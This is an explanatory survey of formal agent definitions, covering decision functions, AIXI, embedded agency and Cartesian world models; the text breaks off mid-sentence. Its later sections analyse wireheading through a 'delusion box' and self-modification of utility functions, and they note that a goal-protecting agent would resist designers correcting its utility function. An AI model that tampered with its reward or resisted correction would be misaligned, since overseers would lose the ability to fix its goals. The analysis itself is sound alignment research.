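# Formal definitions of agency: what an agent values and what it chooses between

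## What a formal definition of an agent has to specify

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "agent" for something that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a firm setting its prices or a chess program. That description is enough for everyday use, but a mathematical theory needs one precise enough to derive what an agent would do in a given situation. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent by four items: a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory, and an interface to the environment. Foster deliberately leaves open what the generator takes as input, how to represent the past, and what it means to satisfy a goal, so a formal definition has to specify all three.

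One example of an agent is the keeper of a level crossing, who can raise or lower the barrier. A bell rings when a train is coming and is otherwise silent. An action is one output of the agent at one moment, here a movement of the barrier. An observation is one input the agent receives from its environment, here a ring or a silence. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The state of the environment is the full condition of everything outside the agent at one moment, including the position of the train and the number of waiting cars. The keeper never sees most of this state. The internal state is whatever the agent carries from one moment to the next, such as a memory of the last bell.

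Two rules are enough to describe how the environment responds to the agent. One takes the environment's current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. The other takes a state and returns the agent's observation. Both rules are deterministic in the simplest models, but in most of the literature they can return probabilities.

A utility function assigns a number to each item of some kind, with higher numbers for items the agent prefers. Suppose it assigns 1 to an open road with no train coming, 0 to a closed road with or without a train coming, and −100 to an open road with a train coming. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that a train is coming one time in ten and that the bell is never wrong.

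The agent itself contributes the remaining part, its decision function, which maps the information available to it to an action. This function is also called a policy, a decision rule or an agent function. Its input may be the whole history or only the internal state, and some definitions add the goal. For example, *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) defines an agent as a map from a history and a goal to an action. The paper notes that such an agent need not use its full history, because the map can ignore most of its input. With two observations and two actions, the keeper has four possible decision functions.

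| Decision function | Bell rings | Bell is silent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lower | lower | lower | 0 |
| Always raise | raise | raise | −9.1 |
| Follow the bell | lower | raise | 0.9 |
| Defy the bell | raise | lower | −10 |

At any one moment, though, the keeper has only two actions. The gap between the number of decision functions and the number of actions grows quickly. If the keeper acts twice and remembers the first bell, a decision function must cover six situations (two after the first observation, four after the second), so there are 64 decision functions but still only two actions at each moment.

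### Two questions

Formal models of agents disagree about what an agent values and what it chooses between, and the table assumed an answer to both. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) treats these as separate choices in defining an agent.

A formal definition of an agent has to specify its utility domain, the kind of item to which its utility function assigns numbers. In the example above, those items are states of the road and the railway. A different keeper might care only about what comes through the bell, and would be just as happy to cut its wire. Another might value lowering the barriers, whether or not a train is coming. A fourth might value being the kind of keeper who follows the bell, whatever the consequences, in which case utility attaches to the decision function itself. Some of these keepers could work the same crossing for years without anyone telling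 them apart, but agents with different utility domains can choose differently when a new option becomes available.

A formal definition of an agent has to specify the object of choice, which is the set of candidates the agent maximises over. The keeper can wait to hear whether the bell rings and then compare two actions, or compare four decision functions beforehand. An action determines only what happens after the observation that actually came, while a decision function also determines what would have happened after the other one. At the crossing, both methods select the same behaviour. Lowering beats raising by 0 to −100 when the bell rings, and raising beats lowering by 1 to 0 when it is silent, which together make up the decision function "follow the bell". Nothing at the crossing reacts to the keeper's decision function except through the actions it produces. Where something does, such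 as a predictor who has studied the keeper, the two methods can give different results.

What an agent values does not determine what it chooses between, or vice versa. For example, an agent can care about states of the world and still choose among whole decision functions.

### Decision functions and the programs that compute them

A decision function maps inputs to outputs without accounting for the time or memory needed to compute them. Real agents need both to choose their actions, and Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, worked out how this affects the definition of a rational agent.

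Russell and Subramanian start from a machine M and the set of programs that M can run. In each time step, M executes a limited number of a program's instructions, updates the internal state and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still calculating. A program l running on M therefore produces one decision function, written Agent(l, M). If the program is slow, the function's present action responds to an observation from long ago. Most decision functions can't be produced by any program on M. Russell and Subramanian call the ones that can "feasible", and they stress that this is a much narrower notion than "computable", because the program must return the right output on time rather than just eventually.

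The classical ideal of perfect rationality picks the decision function with the highest expected utility out of all decision functions, including those that no program on the machine M can implement. In chess under tournament rules, for example, with an ordinary personal computer as M, the ideal player maximises its expected points, and no program on that computer plays like it. A program could search the game to the end and return the best move, but the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Its decision function is bad because it would lose on the clock, even though every move it would eventually make is right.

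Russell and Subramanian's remedy is to change the set over which one maximises. Let p(E) be the probability of environment E, and let U give a number to each complete sequence of environment states. The value of a program l on machine M is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(the sequence of states that Agent(l, M) brings about in E),

with the sum running over all the environments in question. An agent with machine M is bounded-optimal if its program is

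l_opt = argmax V(l, M), taken over all programs l that M can run.

A program's value already accounts for its slowness, because a late move leads to a worse sequence of states. Some program always meets the definition, because the maximum is over programs that the machine can run. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score.

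Finding that program is difficult, but Russell and Subramanian do it for a simple class of agents, using a mail-sorting machine as their example. The machine has to route each letter before the next one arrives, and its program is a sequence of recognition procedures, each with a known running time and quality. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach in larger spaces of programs, so they also define a looser, asymptotic version. A program meets this looser standard if there is some constant k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, comparing worst cases in all sufficiently complex environments.

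In this framework, the designer does the maximising. The utility function defines the designer's problem, and the finished agent need not represent it. What the designer values and chooses between may therefore differ from what the agent values and chooses between. For example, a designer who searches through programs for the best one may well end up with a program that compares single actions.

Most models in this field ignore the resources that computation takes. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that considers every computable environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) includes these resources by counting reading observations, selecting computations and storing their results as work the agent does.

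### The line between agent and world

All these definitions separate the agent from its environment, with only actions passing from agent to environment and only observations passing back. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter were separate substances. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the benefits of this boundary and what goes wrong without it.

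Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he does not appear in the game. He can therefore choose simply by feeding each possible sequence of presses into the function, seeing which gives the most reward, and pressing those buttons.

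Emmy is part of the environment she acts on, so she has no separate function that takes her actions as input. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what she compares when she calls it better than the rest. She is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold even one complete and accurate model of it. She therefore cannot use ordinary Bayesian learning, which starts with a set of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that observation refutes. Because she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, she can improve herself, but she can also damage herself or change her own goals by mistake.

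Emmy is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are like those of its environment. They warn against treating these as four separate problems. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

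Neither question is easy to answer for Emmy. Asking what the maximisation ranges over assumes a set of alternatives and a function that scores them, and the boundary between agent and environment supplied that function. The boundary is a useful idealisation because it makes "choose the best" a well-defined instruction, and it does little harm where the world responds only to the agent's outputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. It describes a clean separation as the usual assumption when there is a single learner, but no longer adequate once the environment may contain other agents that work the same way.

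Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes an intermediate position. It starts with a set of possible choices for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that combines one of each into a history of the world. This keeps the function and the separation between agent and environment, but drops the assumption that the agent has inputs and outputs or persists through time.

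### Causal graphs, interventions and mechanisms

To say that something in the world depends on an agent's decision function as well as on its actions, one needs a notation that keeps the two apart. Causal graphs provide it. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Three nodes of the level crossing form a chain:

B → D → Q

B is the bell, D is the keeper's action, and Q is whether cars queue at the barrier. Each node has a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it, so the probability of any combination of values is the product P(B) · P(D given B) · P(Q given D). Suppose the keeper lowers the barrier when the bell rings and keeps it raised otherwise, and that a lowered barrier causes a queue 80 per cent of the time while a raised one never does.

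An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when an inspector walks into the hut and pulls the lever, whatever the bell is doing. This is written do(D = lower). *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains that such an intervention removes every arrow into D in the graph. The middle factor drops out of the product, which leaves P(B) · P(Q given lower).

Seeing the barrier go down and lowering it now give different answers about the bell. Someone who only sees it go down, and knows the keeper's habits, can conclude that the bell has rung. If they know that the inspector pulled the lever, they learn nothing about the bell, which still has a one in ten chance of ringing. The queue is downstream of the barrier, so its chance is 80 per cent in both cases.

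So far the keeper's decision function is only implicit in the factor P(D given B). We can make it explicit by giving every node an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which represents how that node depends on its other causes. The mechanism variable of B fixes how often the bell rings, and that of Q fixes how traffic responds to the barrier. The mechanism variable of D, written D̃, is the decision function, and its possible values are the four rows of the table. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) already included a node of this kind, a "mapping variable" whose values are all the possible maps from causes to effect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calls D̃ a decision rule variable.

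One can intervene on D̃ as on any other node. Within the three-node chain, do(D = lower) and do(D̃ = always lower) give the same probabilities for the bell and the queue. The two interventions can have different effects when D̃ also directly affects something other than D. Suppose a bus company plans its route around the keeper's standing instructions. New instructions might change the route if they are issued before the company plans it, but pulling the lever once would not.

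Arrows can also run from one mechanism variable to another. If the council closes the road for good and the keeper hears of it in time, the keeper may decide to leave the barrier down permanently. The change in how traffic behaves has then changed the keeper's decision function, so the graph needs an arrow from Q̃ to D̃. If a policeman instead clears the queue on a single afternoon, he intervenes on Q itself, and the keeper's decision function stays the same. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of intervention pre-policy, because it comes before the agent has fixed its decision function, and the second kind post-policy. Causal models commonly assume that the mechanisms in a system are independent of one another. That assumption fails when an agent adapts to how its world works, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Agents* that arrows between mechanisms violate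 it.

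## AIXI and agents that value their own history

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts knowing nothing about its environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as the formal model of Alexei, the player who stands outside his video game. AIXI values only one part of its own history, the rewards it receives. Later authors kept most of the definition and changed what the agent values.

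### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole definition in one line. The agent acts in cycles numbered from 1 to m, where m is the length of its life. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation in two parts. One part, oₖ, is ordinary information such as a camera image, and the other, rₖ, is a number called the reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI's action in cycle k is

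aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The curly brackets contain what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum runs over programs q, each a hypothesis about the environment that outputs observations and rewards given the agent's actions. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition in the brackets keeps only the programs that output exactly this sequence in response to these actions, so a program is permanently excluded once it contradicts what the agent has seen. Each remaining program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. These weights are AIXI's prior, its beliefs before it has observed anything, and they favour simple environments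 without excluding complicated ones. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

The round brackets in the middle contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the observations before it.

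A small example shows why this order matters. Suppose AIXI acts for two cycles, has two buttons to press, and has only two programs left to consider. In both programs the left button gives a reward of 1. The right button gives 0 in program A, which is 3 bits long, and 4 in program B, which is 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A has a probability of 0.8 and B of 0.2. Pressing the right button once has an expected reward of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the left button's 1. But it also reveals which program is true. If the button gives 4, the agent can press it again and get 8 in total. If it gives 0, the agent can switch to the left button and get 1 in total. The expected total is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, whereas pressing the left button twice gives 2. AIXI therefore presses the right button first. An agent that had to choose both presses in advance would do best to press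 the left button twice.

AIXI explores without any special instruction to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as an implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because actions that reduce uncertainty tend to raise later rewards.

In this example, AIXI compares two actions, but the value of each depends on a plan for what to do after every possible later observation. Such a plan is a decision function. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen 2012) gives an equivalent formula that maximises over the decision functions that agree with the agent's actions so far. As at the level crossing, choosing between actions and choosing between decision functions lead to the same actions, because the environment program takes only the agent's actions as input.

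No computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it limit-computable, meaning that a program could output a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Programs can approximate AIXI, however, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

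AIXI serves mainly as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones (those with short programs). AIXI reaches this bound by definition, since it maximises the same average. This makes the result less significant, because the average depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines the length of each program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime rates all actions as equally good. They also show that AIXI does not explore enough to overcome the bias of a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a partial remedy called Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while as if one randomly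 drawn hypothesis were true.

### Four agents that differ in what they value

The total reward in the equation can give way to any other function of the history. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function in this way. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a general agent with two equations:

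v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max{a} v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ{o} ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is a history, |h| is its length, and ha is the same history followed by the action a. The first equation gives the value of a history as its utility u(h), weighted by w(t, |h|), plus the value of the best next action. The weight w(t, |h|), called the horizon function, determines how much utility at time |h| counts for an agent choosing at time t. The second equation gives the value of an action as an average over the next observation, weighted by the agent's beliefs ρ. Together, the equations alternate between maximizing over actions and averaging over observations, as in AIXI.

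Ring and Orseau obtain four agents by specifying u and w. In their notation, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all programs consistent with the history h, and m is a constant.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations meet the goal at this moment, otherwise 0 | 2^(t − k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
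| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 if k − t = m, otherwise 0 |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the prior described above. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and its horizon function halves the value of reaching it with each step of delay. The prediction-seeking agent predicts the observation that is most probable under ρ and earns a point each time it is right.

The knowledge-seeking agent values a history h at −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs it has not ruled out. The agent learns by ruling out programs, which reduces this weight, so the minus sign makes it seek knowledge. In the example with two buttons, pressing the left one rules out nothing and leaves a weight of 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156. Pressing the right one leaves either 1/8 or 1/32, with an average of 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.106. The agent therefore presses the right button,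 and would do so even if that button never gave a worthwhile reward. Only the weight at one fixed distance in the future counts, so the agent will accept learning little for a while in order to know more later.

### The delusion box

Each of these utility functions depends on what the agent observes, so an agent may be able to obtain utility just by controlling its observations. To examine this, Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. When the inner environment outputs an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is the program it has chosen. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign this a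 high probability, P.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show it a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step, so using the box gives an expected average reward of at least P per step. Let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent leaves it alone. If the box does not exist, the agent cannot get more than 1 per step, so leaving the box alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9.

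The box is a short cut for the goal-seeking agent. Suppose the agent's goal is to see a finished house, which a single observation would satisfy, and building the house takes five steps. The box delivers that observation after one step, so using it is worth at least P · 2⁻¹, whereas building is worth at most 2⁻⁵. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/16.

The prediction-seeking agent loses utility whenever it predicts an observation wrongly. On average, a predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors in an environment q, which is more for complicated environments than for simple ones. The agent makes fewer errors learning that there is a delusion box than learning exactly how the world behind it works, because many different programs contain a box and their weights add up. So the agent will be sure of the box while it is still making errors about the world. It can then program the box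 to output a sequence that it predicts perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Such observations are compatible with every environment that contains a box, so ρ(h) can never fall below the total weight of those environments. Real observations can distinguish these environments and bring ρ(h) down towards the weight of the true one. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, but it might still use the box occasionally, for example to find out how the box works.

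The agents that use the box also differ in how much of the world they can still observe. The reward-seeking agent only has to falsify one number, its reward, and can keep the rest of its observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is straightforward once P is high enough, but the agent must explore to raise P, and Leike and Hutter's results show that exploration can fail. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly,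 but do not prove it. Still, Hibbard points out that the arguments work for any way of computing the beliefs ρ, so a better prior would not remove the temptation.

Hutter similarly asked whether a robot with AIXI as its brain would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its own reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and lose its future reward. The agents with the delusion box cannot die, so they would not lose future reward this way. Ring and Orseau later let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which makes death possible. They argue that the reward-seeking agent still uses the box and spends its remaining effort on survival.

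They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. Such an agent looks for observations it cannot predict, but these teach it something only if they are unpredictable because it doesn't know the environment, not because they are random. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the problem in a grid world where a tile next to the starting position emits random observations. Two versions of the agent that seek unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the tile forever. Another version, whose utility is the change in its own beliefs, ignores the tile and explores normally. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the first type entropy-seeking and the second information-seeking.

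### Utility computed from a model of the environment

Most designers want an agent to do something other than gather knowledge, so they need a different way to avoid the box. A utility function of the whole history can take the agent's actions into account and penalise tampering. Mennen considers this only a small improvement. The function still depends only on the agent's history, and the agent would exploit any gap in the rule against tampering.

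Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of its environment. He illustrates this with two of his own motives, wanting his dogs to be happy and wanting to watch a film in the evening. He cannot see the dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. The film fills his eyes and ears with false information, but it does not change this judgement because he knows it is a film.

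The formal version has two steps. In the first, the agent finds the most probable model given its history:

λ(h) = argmax{q} P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that the model q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For example, if q outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the observations 1, 0, 1 have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Multiplying by the prior ρ(q) favours shorter models, as in AIXI.

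In the second step, the agent computes utility from the internal states of this model. It usually cannot be certain which states the model went through, so it averages over the possible sequences of states z:

u(h) = Σ{z} P(z | h, λ(h)) · u′(h, z)

The designer supplies the function u′, which can refer to things in the model that the agent never observes directly.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment randomly sets a variable s to true or false every four steps. At every step the agent bets on the next value of s, and its utility is 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise. The agent can normally observe s, but it also has a delusion box that lets it see whatever value it likes.

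An agent that leaves the box off soon learns this pattern. It is certain to win three of every four bets and has an even chance of winning the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, the agent would lose track of s and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If utility instead depended on whether the bet matched the observation, the agent would turn the box on, because it could make the box display its own bet and score 1 every time.

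An agent with model-based utility has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to estimate what it cares about. In a deterministic environment, this reason disappears once the agent has an accurate model, because it can then predict everything and further observation adds no utility.

Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof that such agents avoid delusion. The method is also difficult in practice because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and so can only describe what to look for, such as "the environment variable that is observed" or a named person and that person's health. The agent first spends a training period learning a model, then tries to match the description to something in it. The match may fail, and Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, but argues that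 it should work where designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions.

Mennen's own solution applies the same idea to AIXI without selecting a single model. It moves the total reward inside the sum over programs and replaces it with U(q, a₁…aₘ), where U is now a utility function. U then scores each program on everything that happens in it, including events the agent never sees. Mennen writes that this removes the danger of wireheading, which means tampering with one's own reward or observations.

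That conclusion assumes that the programs contain the things the utility function is about. AIXI weights a program by its length and by whether it reproduces the observations, and neither criterion requires the program to simulate the rest of the world in detail. Wyeth points out in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that a program may skip computing whatever the agent does not perceive. A program could then predict the agent's observations perfectly but contain no people, leaving a utility function that counts happy people with nothing to count. This problem seems harder than the delusion box, because the agent isn't doing anything wrong.

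### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent that doesn't tamper with its observations might still rewrite its utility function to make it easier to satisfy. Hibbard proved that there is an optimal agent that never does this, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined when agents would choose such changes.

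In their model, every action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the decision function or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent cannot have every possible decision function available, because each one must select the next one after every history, and there are always more ways to make those selections than there are functions to choose from.

Everitt and colleagues use a chess-playing agent as their example. It types its moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It then discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on which of three methods it uses to evaluate the future.

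A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present decision function will go on choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but recognizes that after a modification the new decision function will choose its actions.

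In symbols, let h′ be the history after the next action and observation, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later utility. The values of an action are

Hedonistic: E[u_new(h′) + γ · V(h′, present decision function)]

Ignorant: E[u_present(h′) + γ · V(h′, present decision function)]

Realistic: E[u_present(h′) + γ · V(h′, new decision function)]

where E is the expected value and V continues the same calculation from h′ onwards.

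Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average chess reward of 0.5 per step while trying to win. After typing the command, it has no reason to play well, so its average chess reward drops to 0.1 from the next step on.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in every case. The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after typing the command, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other course of action can be worth more to this type of agent. The ignorant agent values both options equally and might type the command by accident. An agent whose designer assumed a Cartesian boundary is typically ignorant, because its model cannot represent actions that change the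 agent. The realistic agent predicts that its successor will play badly, so it values the command at only 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4 and keeps its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first decision function is optimal, every later one it adopts will choose equally good actions, as measured by the agent's original utility function. If a successor would act worse after some possible observation, adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers all optimal realistic agents, which make only harmless changes even when they break ties arbitrarily.

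The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs about the environment depend on past modifications. It also covers only changes to the utility function that the agent itself chooses. A realistic agent that values reward might leave its utility function alone and hack the chess program to report wins, which is the same problem as the delusion box.

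Protecting a goal is not always desirable, either. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may prefer to stop learning and keep its current goal. It may also remove a built-in tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

### Histories that stop

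The agents described so far in this section assign utility to histories without accounting for whether those histories continue. This is a problem for AIXI because its prior includes programs that output a few observations and then either halt or compute forever without producing another. The prior has to include them because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign a 50 per cent chance to a bell ringing and a 40 per cent chance to it staying silent, with the other 10 per cent missing. Beliefs of this kind are called semimeasures.

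Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had to deal with the missing probability in order to extend AIXI to a general class of utility functions. In their definition, u assigns a number to every history, whether it is infinite or stops after some step, and AIXI's decision function is

π = argmax{π} E[u(history) | π]

where the expected value uses AIXI's prior over environments. The maximum runs over whole decision functions, and rewards have become optional.

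Not every utility function works in this formula. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) shows that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every decision function undefined, under assumptions that are plausible, with perhaps one exception. Wyeth and Hutter also require continuity, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference. In their example of a utility function that isn't continuous, an agent can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best decision function. Mennen describes an agent in a similar situation that waits forever and ends up with 0.

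The definition leaves it to designers to find a good utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth does not expect it to be easy to write one that is both safe and useful.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, the missing probability is equivalent to the chance of entering a state in which every later reward is 0. Such an agent therefore prefers to die if all the rewards in life are negative. The paper also finds that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the probability of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true probability is.

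The other interpretation is that the missing probability represents ignorance. A program that stops makes no further predictions, and the history may continue in any way. Wyeth and Hutter handle this with a Choquet integral, a kind of expected value for incomplete probabilities. In their setting, this amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

They use an environment with two actions to illustrate the calculation. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so the first counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth

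1 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/4 + 1 · 1/8 + … = 1

For the risky action, each term also includes the probability that the history has lasted long enough for the reward to arrive:

2 · 1/2 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 · 1/4 + 2 · 1/8 · 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

If stopping means death, the agent should therefore play safe.

Under the ignorance interpretation, the history goes on after the predictions run out, and the worst that can happen is a reward of 1 at every later step, since no lower reward exists in this environment. The predictions run out at the first step with a probability of 1/2, leaving rewards worth 1 in total. They run out at the second step with a probability of 1/4, leaving rewards worth 1/2, and so on. This adds

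1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/8 · 1/4 + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

The risky action is now worth 4/3, and the agent should take it every time. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would add nothing, and both interpretations would give 2/3.

Wyeth argues that interpreting the missing probability as "death" is forced. AIXI's programs describe a stream of observations, not the machine AIXI runs on, and a simple program might stop at many points that have nothing to do with that machine being destroyed. AIXI could also expect to be destroyed without expecting the stream to end, since it might predict blank observations and actions that no longer have any effect.

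The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value of a decision function ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone is not a reason to assume the worst. One could instead ignore programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the two-action environment, this would remove the danger and make the risky action worth 2.

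## The Cartesian world model and four kinds of thing an agent can value

AIXI values the rewards it receives, while the agents that Hibbard and Mennen designed value states of the environment. Such agents are easier to compare within a single model where only the utility domain varies. Xu and Hubinger provide one in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. Their model keeps the Cartesian boundary but gives the agent an internal state, whereas AIXI bases its actions on its whole history.

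### One step of the model

A Cartesian world model has seven parts, written (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute). E is the set of environment states, O the set of observations, I the set of internal states and A the set of actions. The other three parts are functions, and each of them returns probabilities:

- execute(e, a) gives the next environment state e′, from the present state e and the action a.
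- observe(e′, a) gives the observation o, from the new state and the action.
- orient(o, i) gives the next internal state i′, from the observation and the present internal state i.

Suppose that at the start of a step, no train is coming (e) and the keeper of the level crossing remembers silence (i). The keeper raises the barrier (a). A train then approaches (e′), the bell rings (o), and the keeper remembers a ring (i′). The next step starts from e′ and i′.

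The seven parts do not include the agent's decision function, which Xu and Hubinger call "decide". This function takes only the internal state as input, so an observation can affect an action only by first changing the internal state. The agent cannot use any information it fails to store there.

### What the agent can value

Each step t produces a context cₜ = (e, i, a, o), containing one item of each kind. The type T of a utility function is the set of kinds it takes as input, so T can be any of the sixteen subsets of {E, O, I, A}. The empty subset is the type for an agent that cares about nothing it could affect, and four subsets contain a single kind.

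| The agent values | Xu and Hubinger's examples |
|---|---|
| Environment states | A paperclip maximiser; a utilitarian who gives no weight to their own welfare |
| Observations | A video game player that values the sight of its score; a person who would choose a perfect virtual life |
| Internal states | A robot that cares only about inner peace; a person who values only their own pleasure |
| Actions | A robot that just wants to twitch; a person who follows moral rules whatever the consequences |

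Agents often value more than one kind of thing. A utilitarian who refuses to lie has type {E, A}, and a question-answering system that values different answers to different questions has type {I, A}. AIXI has type {O}, because its rewards are part of its observations. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent values its whole history, so it fits the model only if its internal state stores that history.

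The agent maximises

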